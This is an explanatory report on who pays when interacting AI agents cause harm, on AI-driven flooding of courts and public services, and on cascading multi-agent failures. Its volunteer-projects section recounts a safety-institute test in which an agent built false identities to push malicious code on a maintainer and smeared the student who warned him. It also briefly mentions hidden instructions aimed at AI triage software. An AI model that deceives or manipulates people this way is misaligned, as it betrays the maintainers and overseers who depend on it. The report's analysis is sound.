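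### Whose product was defective

Under product liability, an injured person can claim compensation by showing that a product was defective and that the defect harmed her, without proving that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly includes software and will apply to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). If a developer updates an assistant every few weeks, lawyers may have to argue about which update was substantial.

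The traveller couldn't recover her €900 under the directive. It covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of data not used for work, but not purely financial loss. The hotel couldn't claim under it either, because only natural persons can.

Suppose instead that the traveller has asthma and asks for a room without feather bedding. The platform's agent drops this request when it shortens the message, and she ends up in hospital. The directive would now apply. A court would ask whether each product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, taking into account the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. This test suits agents well because an agent that is safe by itself could be defective if it handles other agents' messages badly.

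The directive also makes her case easier to prove. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused her injury, if she shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove fully. The defendant can try to rebut these presumptions. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the defendant's liability to her.

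If several companies are liable for the same injury, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them. But each company must itself be liable under the directive, so the injured person still has to connect each one to a defect. A company can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence may apply to failures that appear only when unfamiliar agents interact. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, and some people may use such software to run their own agents.

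### Where claims break down

In the original €900 booking, each company has a plausible defence. The hotel used its label as its terms define it, the platform kept the most important word, and the assistant read "flexible cancellation" as many people would. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists the problems in such cases: identifying the agent mainly accountable for the harm, deciding what a developer or user should have foreseen when their agent dealt with a stranger's agent, and dividing the liability. Negligence law can hold several careless companies responsible for one loss, but it doesn't help the person harmed if none of them was careless.

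The companies could agree in advance how to share losses, but their contract wouldn't settle the claims of outsiders, such as the guest the hotel turned away. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which examines how English law applies to new technology, has left open how such contracts would interact with negligence and agency law when several AI agents are involved.

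Evidence is another obstacle. In Moffatt's case, Air Canada was best placed to show what the reduced fare would have been. When it produced no evidence, the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. In the hotel booking, the hotel has a record of its offer, the platform has a record of the shortened version, and the assistant's provider has a record of how the assistant interpreted it. The traveller might have to sue all three to see the whole exchange. Six hours of an expert's time at €150 an hour would cost as much as her claim is worth.

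The hotel can also be the victim, for example if an agent with no identifiable owner books the room with a stolen card and the card company takes back the €900. Under the model law, the booking belongs to whoever used the agent, but the hotel can't identify that person and so has nobody to sue. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a related problem on platforms where thousands of agents influence one another, since a harmful action may not be traceable to any one person's choices. It suggests examining the platform operator's conduct, because letting agents interact without moderation is itself a decision about safety. The victim would then have someone to sue, but would get no compensation if the operator had taken reasonable care.

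### Who should pay first

Strict liability for deployers would make a company that deploys an agent pay for any harm the agent causes, even if the company was not careless. The company chose the agent, set its permissions and profits from it. DLA Piper suggests that courts are already moving in this direction for chatbots' statements on companies' own websites. The main objection is that a deployer may be unable to inspect or correct the model it uses, so a small hotel could have to pay for a fault it had no way to find. The rule would also still require the court to decide which agent caused the loss when several interact. The traveller deployed one of the agents herself, so a rule that covered individuals could make her liable for part of the loss.

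Making developers liable would put the cost on the companies best able to change the models. A fault that costs each traveller €900 may not be worth a lawsuit to any one of them, but a developer that had to pay for thousands of such faults would have a strong reason to fix them. But a developer can't know how every hotel defines "flexible" or what every deployer lets its agent do. If it had to pay for all the resulting harm, it might raise its prices or refuse risky but useful work.

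In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes choosing the liability rule according to how a person and an agent worked together. Courts would apply product law if the agent was only a tool. If the person and the agent planned the task together, courts would borrow from the rules on independent contractors and professional malpractice. If the agent drifted from its task, courts would combine strict product liability with a rule from employment law, under which an employer is liable for harm an employee causes during a small detour from work but not during a "frolic" of his own. Yao's approach is useful for comparing the assistant's actions with the traveller's instructions, but less so for judging the whole booking, because the three agents had different instructions and each may have followed its own.

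Joint liability would let the traveller collect the full €900 from any one of the responsible companies and leave the companies to settle their shares later. Suppose a court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the platform, 30% to the assistant's provider and 20% to the hotel. If the provider is bankrupt and each company owes only its own share, the traveller gets €630. Under joint liability, she can collect €900 from the platform, which then recovers €180 from the hotel. The platform pays €720 in the end, although its share was €450, unless the law makes the hotel cover part of the provider's €270. This is fairer to the traveller than to the platform. Working out the shares could also cost more than €900, so companies that often deal with each other would do better to agree on fixed percentages.

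The way companies divide losses also affects whether anyone prevents them. Suppose this misunderstanding happens once in 10,000 bookings and costs an average of 9 cents per booking. Any of the three companies could prevent it by adding a compulsory field for cancellation terms, at a cost of 5 cents per booking. A company that bears the whole loss would add the field, for a net saving of 4 cents per booking. If the three share losses equally, each would have to spend 5 cents to save 3, so none would add it. The final shares should therefore depend on who could have prevented the loss most cheaply. In this booking that is probably the platform, since its agent handles both the hotel's wording and the version the assistant receives.

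### Insurance

Governments could require companies to insure their agents, as they require drivers to insure their cars. The traveller would then get her money even if the responsible company went bankrupt, and insurers could charge less for agents that pass good tests. Many countries also have a fund for the victims of uninsured or untraceable drivers. A similar fund could compensate the hotel when nobody can find an agent's owner, although careful companies would have to pay for harm caused by the agents of owners who hide.

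The strongest objection to compulsory insurance for agents is that many agents may fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers a million bookings a day and one in 10,000 leads to a €900 claim, so it pays about €90,000 a day. If a faulty update to a widely used model raises the rate to one in 100, the insurer owes €9 million for a single day. Car insurance works partly because most crashes happen independently of each other. Compulsory cover for agents would therefore need payment limits or government support for extreme losses, and insurers would need to know which customers depend on the same model.

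General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, so the platform would probably need a policy for professional or technology errors to cover a €900 loss. Some insurers are narrowing their cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude harm caused by generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors.

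In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London also began offering a specialist policy, developed by the company Armilla, that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did at the start, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. This could protect the platform after a bad update, but it would be less useful for the hotel booking, in which all three agents may have been working as well as they did at the start.

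### Duties to keep records

Requiring companies to keep records would support all these remedies, because courts and insurers need to know what happened before they can divide a loss. Yao treats the log of a person's interactions with an agent as the main evidence and proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that includes checking the limits of a task and keeping logs that investigators can use. An assistant that met this standard would have compared the hotel's full terms with the traveller's request before paying.

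Keeping records costs money and puts privacy at risk, and the records are of little use to the traveller if the companies won't share them. A legislature could extend the directive's approach to financial losses, so that a company that failed to produce its record of the exchange would have to prove that its agent wasn't at fault. For small bookings, it might be simplest for the platform to refund the traveller and then recover the money from the other companies, which have the staff and records to dispute the claim.

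### Legal status for agents and groups

The most radical proposal is to make an agent, or a group of agents, legally responsible itself. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that the law of civil wrongs treats AI systems as objects, which can cause harm but can't be responsible for it. The law already treats one kind of non-human, the company, as a person that can own property, make contracts and pay damages even when no employee is to blame. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) uses company law as a model for assigning liability to groups of agents.

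*Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026) is an interview with Christian List, a philosopher who helped develop the theory of group agency. On this theory, some organisations are literally agents, over and above their members. List says an agent must represent its environment in some way, have goals, and be able to act on its environment to pursue them. A well-organised company can meet these conditions, unlike a crowd moving through a square.

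List sees a parallel between companies and AI because both can cause harm that nobody can trace to any person's choices. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Society can treat such harm like an avalanche and blame nobody, or it can close the gap, as it did by making companies liable. List doesn't claim that the parallel is complete. A court can punish a company by taking its assets, and he asks what the equivalent would be for an AI system.

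Critics of group agency regard a company's "beliefs" and "goals" as figures of speech for what its members think and do. If they are right, holding a group of AI agents responsible may distract courts from the people who built and deployed it. Even if List is right, people could use an AI system's legal personality to shield themselves from liability, as the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars warned in 2017. If the platform assigned its booking agent to a legal person with €100 in its account, the traveller would still lose €800 after winning her case.

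Lawmakers could require any AI recognised as a legal person to hold enough money or insurance to pay for the harm it might cause. But they could impose the same requirement on the company that deploys the agent, without creating a new kind of legal person. UNCITRAL takes the more cautious view that automated systems are tools with no will or legal personality of their own. Argentina's government has considered recognising companies run by AI, as Franklin mentions in the interview.

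Group agency wouldn't settle who is responsible for the hotel booking in any case. The three agents had different goals and no shared plan, so they resemble List's crowd more than a company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a better candidate for group agency, since they shared information, assigned tasks and pursued a common aim. But they all belonged to OpenAI, which can already own property, appear in court and pay damages.

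## Keeping courts, public offices and volunteer projects working under agent traffic

The traveller who lost €900 on a hotel room might once have dropped the matter, because finding the right court, learning its rules and writing a claim would have taken several evenings. An AI assistant can draft the claim in minutes. If thousands of other customers file claims this way, the same number of judges will have to decide many more cases.

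Many institutions have relied on this effort to limit demand, often without planning to. Governments design services around an expected level of use, as the Dutch research organisation TNO points out in *When AI floods government services*. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI, that strains a service. AI can help people understand the rules, fill in forms and cope with the stress of dealing with officials, and demand tends to rise when any of this gets easier. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, years before today's AI, reports rose by 33%.

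### How a backlog builds

Suppose an office can decide 1,100 cases a week and receives 1,000, so it has no backlog. If filings rise by 30%, it receives 1,300 a week and the backlog grows by 200 each week. After half a year, 5,200 cases are waiting, which is nearly five weeks of work. If filings then fell back to 1,000, the office could clear only 100 old cases a week and would need a year to catch up.

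Longer filings have a similar effect. If the office still receives 1,000 cases a week but each takes 30% longer to decide, it can decide only about 846 a week, so 4,000 are waiting after half a year. If filings increase in both number and length, the backlog reaches 11,800, more than the two separate backlogs combined.

### People who write with AI and agents that act alone

Nearly all the flooding that Schmitz and colleagues found comes from people who write something with AI and then file it themselves. They started with 2,288 government services in 12 countries and kept 84 cases in which officials or a credible outside source blamed AI for a change in demand. In 87% of these, the cause was legally sophisticated text that AI had made easy to produce. They found no clear signs yet of agents using government websites on their own, but such agents would be harder to notice because a short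 online form looks the same whether a person or an agent fills it in.

The time each case takes limits how many a person can file by hand, but an agent acting alone removes that limit. A writer for Computer Weekly estimates that an agent could appeal against a household's council tax band with one click, for about 12p. At that price, a claims company could file 10,000 appeals for about £1,200.

The 84 cases are better evidence that the problem is widespread than that AI is the main cause. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, but demand also depends on the economy and policy changes, and some increases began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

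### Courts and tribunals

British employment tribunals have seen one of the sharpest increases in claims. Workers pay no fee to bring a claim and rarely have to pay the employer's costs if they lose, so it was mainly the effort involved that discouraged weak claims. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that claims rose by 39% in a year, and that the backlog of individual claims grew by 55% to 64,000 in the year to March 2026.

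AI's influence is clearest in applications for interim relief, in which a dismissed worker asks the tribunal to order the employer to take her back or keep paying her until the case is decided. There used to be about 20 of these a year, but most tribunal offices now receive about 20 a month. The tribunals' presidents, Barry Clarke and Susan Walker, think AI is a likely cause of this increase and of claims becoming more complex.

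AI may explain less of the backlog itself. The tribunals also resolved cases at a lower rate, perhaps because claims were longer or too few staff were available to hear them. Danielle Parsons, an employment lawyer, says the system has lacked resources for many years.

Cases rose by 55% in 2025 at some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, and the courts largely blame AI. Schmitz and colleagues report that some letters were more than 4,000 pages long, and they found no evidence that claimants were more likely to win.

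American researchers Anand Shah and Joshua Levy ran 1,600 randomly chosen court documents through a commercial AI detector. It flagged 1% of documents from 2023 and 18% from 2026, according to The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of civil suits filed in 2026 in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases.

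Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark behind Shah and Levy's detector contained no legal text, and that such detectors disproportionately flag the writing of non-native English speakers. The Stanford researchers calibrated their detectors for the study because general ones perform poorly on legal vocabulary. Even a perfect detector could not show whether a litigant who used AI would have stayed out of court without it.

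An increase can also be wrongly blamed on AI. Australia's Federal Court assigned judges 861 proceedings involving people without lawyers in the year to mid-2026, up 80% from 477 the year before. EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) notes that the court's figures do not show a link between the rise and AI.

### Public offices and employers

In British public offices, the length of complaints seems to have grown much more than the number of requests. Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above the previous peak. Local government lawyers say complaints that used to be two pages long are now often ten times longer, and some reach 200 pages, according to BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*. A caseworker for a Labour member of parliament estimates that AI was involved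 in about half the emails her office receives. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* reports that staff are doing the extra work without extra budget.

A long letter takes time to read even when most of it is useless. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Guardian's reporting, describes letters that cite foreign court cases with no force in Britain. Staff still have to read them, because they may also contain a genuine complaint about a disabled person's care.

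Public consultations are exposed too, since they usually accept comments of any length from anyone. The cases in Schmitz and colleagues include comments on British local plans, German environmental assessments and Japan's energy plan. Officials in Germany and Japan dismissed responses in batches, and the Japanese authorities also blocked submissions from certain internet addresses. These measures seem to have worked, but officials could also dismiss a comment that a resident wrote herself if it resembled the others in a batch.

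Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain on public services so far as moderate and expect governments to be able to stop most surges. They worry more that governments will do it with fees and other barriers that keep out people who need the services. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* makes the study sound more alarming, presenting it as a warning that public authorities will soon run out of capacity.

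Employers probably face the same problem, but there is less evidence because companies don't have to publish how many job applications they receive. A carefully written cover letter used to suggest that the applicant wanted that particular job. If an applicant's AI assistant can write one for each of 200 vacancies, the employer learns much less from the letter and still has to choose among the applicants.

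### Volunteer projects

Open-source software projects often depend on volunteer maintainers to decide which changes proposed by strangers are good enough to accept. There are no figures for maintainers comparable to the courts' figures, but agents have approached people in these projects directly.

In February 2026, Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database, received an email offering help from an agent called Kai Gritun. The agent described itself as autonomous and said that OpenClaw had already accepted at least six of its changes. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports a warning from Lawson's employer, the security company Socket, that agents could build reputations by making large numbers of contributions. An attacker could later exploit that trust to slip harmful code into important software.

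A more serious case arose in July during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent working on a hacking exercise tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, created several false identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. SC World's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer. The agent tried to discredit the student from another false account, but the maintainer refused the code.

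AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, most of them part of one agent's sustained effort, and no evidence of real-world harm. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. In some runs, faulty instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve legitimately. The incident therefore can't show how often maintainers will face such agents in ordinary use.

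It does show that a maintainer can't assume that several friendly comments come from several people. Later agents also found and reused fake accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI adds that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents from succeeding. A volunteer reading 50 proposed changes in an evening can give each one less attention than a volunteer reading five.

### A conference that changed its rules

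STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the past two years. Its program committee says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI now lets people write papers that solve important problems without understanding those problems. These authors may be unable to answer basic questions when they present the work.

For the 2027 conference, STOC therefore limits each person to five submissions. Every listed author must be human, and their names and papers are public. An author must record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, with some conditions on disclosure and consent.

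Requiring a video puts some of the effort back on the author. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help prepare the slides, but an author must appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. The rule adds little work for reviewers because they do not have to watch the videos, which could take more than 800 hours in total.

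The public list of submissions to STOC shows 1,665 papers, about twice the usual number, though some may not meet the video requirement. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. The rules didn't prevent a surge, but nobody knows how large it would have been without them. If the 99 committee members arrange three readings of every paper, each member is responsible for about 50 readings, compared with 24 if there were 800 papers.

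The cap applies to each person, so a group can submit more papers by listing fewer authors on each. Four colleagues who put all their names on every paper can submit five papers in total, but they can submit 20 if each submits alone. Making authors' names public also has a drawback, because anonymous review protects unknown authors from reviewers who favour famous ones. The committee calls the rules experiments, and authors can ask for exceptions.

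### People who could not file before

Institutions should want some of the extra filings. The US National Center for State Courts (NCSC) gives the example of an Arkansas homeowner who paid a contractor $25,000 to remodel her bathroom and got nothing. A lawyer may cost too much for a claim of that size, but an AI system wrote her a decent petition that needed only minor changes.

Many people are in her position. Arbel (2025) argues in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* that barriers to justice prevent people from pursuing most of their legal claims. Speakers at a Stanford conference said that three-quarters of litigants in American courts appear without a lawyer (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*). AI can help courts as well as litigants. According to a judge quoted by The Executive Brief, arguments are often easier to follow when AI has helped draft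 them, despite the errors.

Arbel warns that worse delivery of justice may offset gains in access to it. A worker with a strong claim gains little from filing it in an afternoon if the tribunal can't hear it for years, and Parsons says some British employment claims may have to wait until 2030 or beyond. Mach (2026) reports in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* that Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal warned litigants in October that courts cannot give irrelevant AI filings unlimited attention. It is hard to hold back irrelevant filings without also losing the homeowner's.

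### Fees and quotas

An office that already takes payments can introduce a fee quickly. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for information requests because of AI-generated ones. But a fee selects people by what they can afford, which has little to do with the strength of their case. Suppose a court charges £30 per claim. A company that wins one in five of its £200 claims expects £40 from each on average, so it keeps filing. A cleaner owed £150 in wages may be unable to spare £30, even with an excellent case. The court could waive the fee for people on low incomes, but staff would then have to check who qualifies. Schmitz and colleagues note that many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications.

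Quotas work best when a few people file a great deal. They do little when many people file once each, and they don't stop anyone from filing a 200-page complaint. They also shut out people with good reason to file often, such as a tenant whose landlord keeps breaking the law.

The machine-learning conference ICLR lets each author submit up to 20 papers, but authors who have never published at a major conference in the field can submit only one. A newcomer with two good papers therefore has to hold one back. Despite these limits, ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027 by STOC's count, three times as many as the year before.

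Some British public bodies instead limit the length of complaints or require a fixed template, which deals directly with padding. These rules are most likely to hurt people with complicated problems, so an office could let them send more if a caseworker asks for it.

### Proof of identity and of understanding

Quotas are easy to evade if one person can pose as ten. A digital identity system lets an office count requests per person automatically, and it can save everyone time by filling in details the government already holds. More than 100 jurisdictions have such systems, though their quality varies widely. Technical identifiers that link an agent to the person or organization it acts for could eventually help too. Identity checks shut out people without the right documents, and both these checks and agent identifiers can deter whistleblowers. Identity checks would also do little to help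 an employment tribunal whose claimants already give their real names.

Requiring proof of understanding puts a greater burden on the person who files. STOC can demand a long talk because presenting research is part of an academic's job. A court that demanded one would shut out people who speak the language poorly, have certain disabilities or can't take time off work. Many of these people have only recently become able to file, with the help of AI.

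A public office could avoid some of this by asking people about the facts of their case, not the law. The homeowner may be unable to explain the legal basis of her petition, but she can easily say what she paid and what the contractor failed to do. Somebody who let an agent file 100 claims would struggle to answer such questions about each one. The office would need about three full-time employees to ask them, since five-minute calls for 1,300 cases a week take 108 hours.

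### Agents that sort incoming work

Governments turned to AI themselves in 21 of Schmitz and colleagues' 84 cases, usually for one step, such as analysing public comments or detecting fake medical certificates. Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies. If summaries cut the time per case by 20%, the office that decides 1,100 cases a week could decide 1,375, enough to keep up with 1,300 filings.

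Letting the software reject filings is much riskier. If it wrongly rejects one in 50 of the office's 1,000 original cases, 20 people a week lose their chance of a decision, and the backlog figures look better as a result. Those people are likely to have unusual problems or ways of writing. A filter that rejects text for looking AI-written would also penalise people writing in a second language. Some senders will hide instructions for the software in their letters. It is safer to let AI summarise filings, group duplicates and point out missing documents, while a person makes any decision to refuse. Many countries' laws also restrict fully automated decisions.

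Redesigning the service would help most people like the homeowner. A form with short fields for the payment, the date and the missing work would take her a few minutes to fill in, with or without AI, and a clerk could read it in a minute. Where a government already knows that someone qualifies for a benefit, it could pay that person without an application. But such changes can take years and often need new laws. Schmitz and colleagues count 13 cases of redesign, all small, such as a South Korean service for checking whether a case number is genuine.

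They expect governments caught unprepared by a surge in requests to use fees and similar barriers, because nothing else works quickly enough. They recommend that governments first identify the services most at risk, such as tax refunds and court claims, where a successful request is worth money and the difficulty of applying has kept people away. Some services will also need larger budgets even if they process every request on time. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on how many eligible people have claimed in the past.

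## Containing failures that spread between organisations

When a fault spreads from one organisation's agents to another's, people may have only minutes to contain it, whereas a public office with a growing backlog has weeks to hire staff or redesign a form. There may also be nobody with the authority to stop all the agents involved.

Suppose a delivery company's tracking agent develops a fault one night and reports 100,000 parcels as lost, about 200 from each of 500 shops. The shops' returns agents refund the customers, and their purchasing agents order replacement stock. Suppliers' agents respond to the jump in orders by rationing goods, so purchasing agents at other shops order early to avoid running out. By morning, shops that have never used the delivery company can't get some goods, such as boots.

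### How a local fault becomes a general one

Whether a fault spreads or dies out depends on how many new failures each failure causes. If 100 failures each cause 0.8 more on average, the next round has 80, the one after that has 64, and the total never exceeds 500. If each causes 1.2 more, the tenth round alone adds about 620 and the total passes 3,200. Blocking a third of the routes along which the fault spreads would cut the 1.2 to 0.8, so the fault would die out even if people hadn't found every faulty agent. Staff have about ten days to do this before the tenth round if each round takes a day, but only about ten minutes if each takes a minute, which is too little time to arrange a call.

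Organisations that share a supplier can also fail at the same time without spreading the failure to one another. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Disconnecting those computers from one another would not have prevented the crashes, because each computer received the update directly. Agents that run on the same model could all make the same mistake at once, then spread the failure by reacting to one another's mistakes.

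Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* illustrates such a chain with a fictional disaster set in July 2028. A bug disrupts a major internet provider, and its customers' agents automatically start servers at other cloud firms. Those firms' agents misclassify the surge as a cyberattack and lock customers out. Companies switch to their own on-site servers, which use so much electricity that power utilities' agents impose rolling blackouts. Driverless cars that depend on the cloud pull over and trap ambulances, while small investors' agents trade on the turmoil until the authorities close the markets.

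The story shows how a precaution can pass a fault on to other organisations, though not how likely such a disaster is. Moving to another cloud firm, locking out a suspected attacker and cutting power to protect the grid are all sensible when one organisation does them alone.

### The flash crash of 2010

The best-documented real case took place in American financial markets on 6 May 2010. Chilton (2010), a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, says in *Crash Cart* that bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous, and that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. One firm then began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth $4.1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$4.1-billion trade set off Wall Street ‘flash crash,’ report finds* (2010).

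WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the firm used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes. Linking sales to volume normally stops a large seller from overwhelming the market, but volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast-trading firms then pass the same contracts back and forth until the minute's volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though no new buyers have arrived.

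FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the sequence:

- Between 2:41 and 2:44 pm, the program, fast-trading firms and other sellers pushed the price of the contracts down by about 3%. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap contracts and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
- Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, fast-trading firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.

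One second later, a safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. The regulators' joint report found that selling pressure eased during the pause and that the price began to recover soon after.

Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* reports that more than 300 shares and funds moved over 60% from their latest prices, with some trades at a penny or less and others at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal in about 20 minutes, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

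People still disagree about what caused the crash. The joint report emphasised the selling program, but CME, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the program had accounted for less than 9% of trading while it ran. Chilton thought there was no single culprit. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) points to faulty information, since the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities arrived 5 to 20 seconds late, or more. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to manipulating the market, but economists dispute how much this contributed to the crash.

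These explanations are compatible, which makes prevention difficult. Banning the selling program would have left the late quotes, the false orders and the shortage of buyers in place, and another large sale could have triggered a similar failure.

### How trading halts work

American markets already had circuit breakers, rules that stop all trading after a large fall, but Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes that the crash triggered none of them. Many firms used their own trading pauses, according to the regulators' joint report, but one firm's pause doesn't stop the others from trading.

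After the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved halts that apply on every exchange. For most large companies, a share can trade only within 5% of its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses everywhere for five minutes. The SEC also lowered the thresholds for stopping the whole market. Trading now halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, though neither halt applies near the end of the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. The 7% threshold stopped trading four times in March 2020.

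Halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, the limits on individual securities triggered 1,278 pauses, many of them in funds that hold a collection of shares. Traders usually keep a fund's price in line with the value of the shares it holds, but they couldn't do this reliably when a fund or its holdings might stop trading at any moment.

This kind of halt depends on conditions that don't hold for agents on the open internet. In a stock market, every order passes through a known exchange, which can refuse it. Everyone can use prices to measure trouble. Exchange members have agreed to obey the rules, and a regulator can punish those who don't. Most investors can also wait 15 minutes. In the parcel example, the shops' agents send messages through dozens of separate systems, and no single measure comparable to a 7% fall in share prices would show that refunds and orders for new stock had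 gone wrong together.

Some companies could still act as partial circuit breakers. A payment network could delay refunds, a marketplace could stop agents from placing orders, and a developer could suspend its model. Each of these measures would affect only some of the agents, and a developer can't suspend a model that people have downloaded to their own computers.

### What financial authorities said in 2026

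Financial regulators have thought about these problems more than most because they already watch for firms that fail together. In April, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability told members of parliament that financial firms had not yet adopted agents in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could grow quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

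By November the Bank of England was more worried. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) stated that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics", and that common technologies and providers were tying financial firms more closely together. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, summarised in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 46% of full respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Bank still considered that firms were making limited use of agents in the most important financial functions.

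One of its concerns is that agents could speed up movements of deposits. If 100,000 customers each keep £10,000 at a bank, and their assistants all withdraw it within an hour of the same rumour, the bank loses £1 billion in deposits before its managers have met. Each assistant might still be serving its customer well. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, that trading agents could also collude and make it harder for others to find buyers and sellers.

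In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. She also doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes. She raised these as questions for further work, and the Bank of England has not announced a kill switch. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has set out 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. They cover areas such as testing and incident management, which each institution can improve by itself. But good practice at every bank wouldn't necessarily stop all the banks' agents from selling at once.

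Britain also lets financial regulators directly oversee suppliers on which many financial firms depend, once the Treasury has designated them as critical third parties. As of April, the Treasury had designated none. In The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), Meg Hillier, who chairs parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused". A minister replied that the first decisions should come during 2026.

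### Simulations of shared mistakes

The central banks have not yet published results from their main experiment. *Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes a simulated market in which agents act as portfolio managers. The BIS, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank plan to study what makes the agents behave alike, how similar behaviour amplifies stress and which interventions help.

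Academic researchers have got further. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how similar the rest were. If N models each have a variance of σ² in this remaining part, and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is

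(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as the number of models grows. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so ten models would have a combined variance of about 0.011, and a thousand would still have 0.010. If the models behaved independently, ten would have a combined variance of 0.002.

More capable models behaved more alike, while models from the same developer were not significantly more similar than models from different ones. Banks may therefore gain less than they expect by choosing different suppliers, though seven models are a small sample. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study with a similar result, in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

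Similar behaviour among agents isn't always harmful. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market of AI traders and random traders. When the AI traders had accurate information, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as the AI traders' share of the market grew. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) likewise found that AI traders kept prices near true value and produced smaller bubbles than people do, even though their strategies varied less than people's.

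The benefit disappeared when all the traders read the same false commentary. In every round, Ross and colleagues showed them eight comments claiming that the asset's stated value was 25–30% too high. In markets made up entirely of AI traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Every trade had pushed the price towards the asset's true value when the commentary was ordinary, but only 42% of trades by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so when it was false, which is worse than chance.

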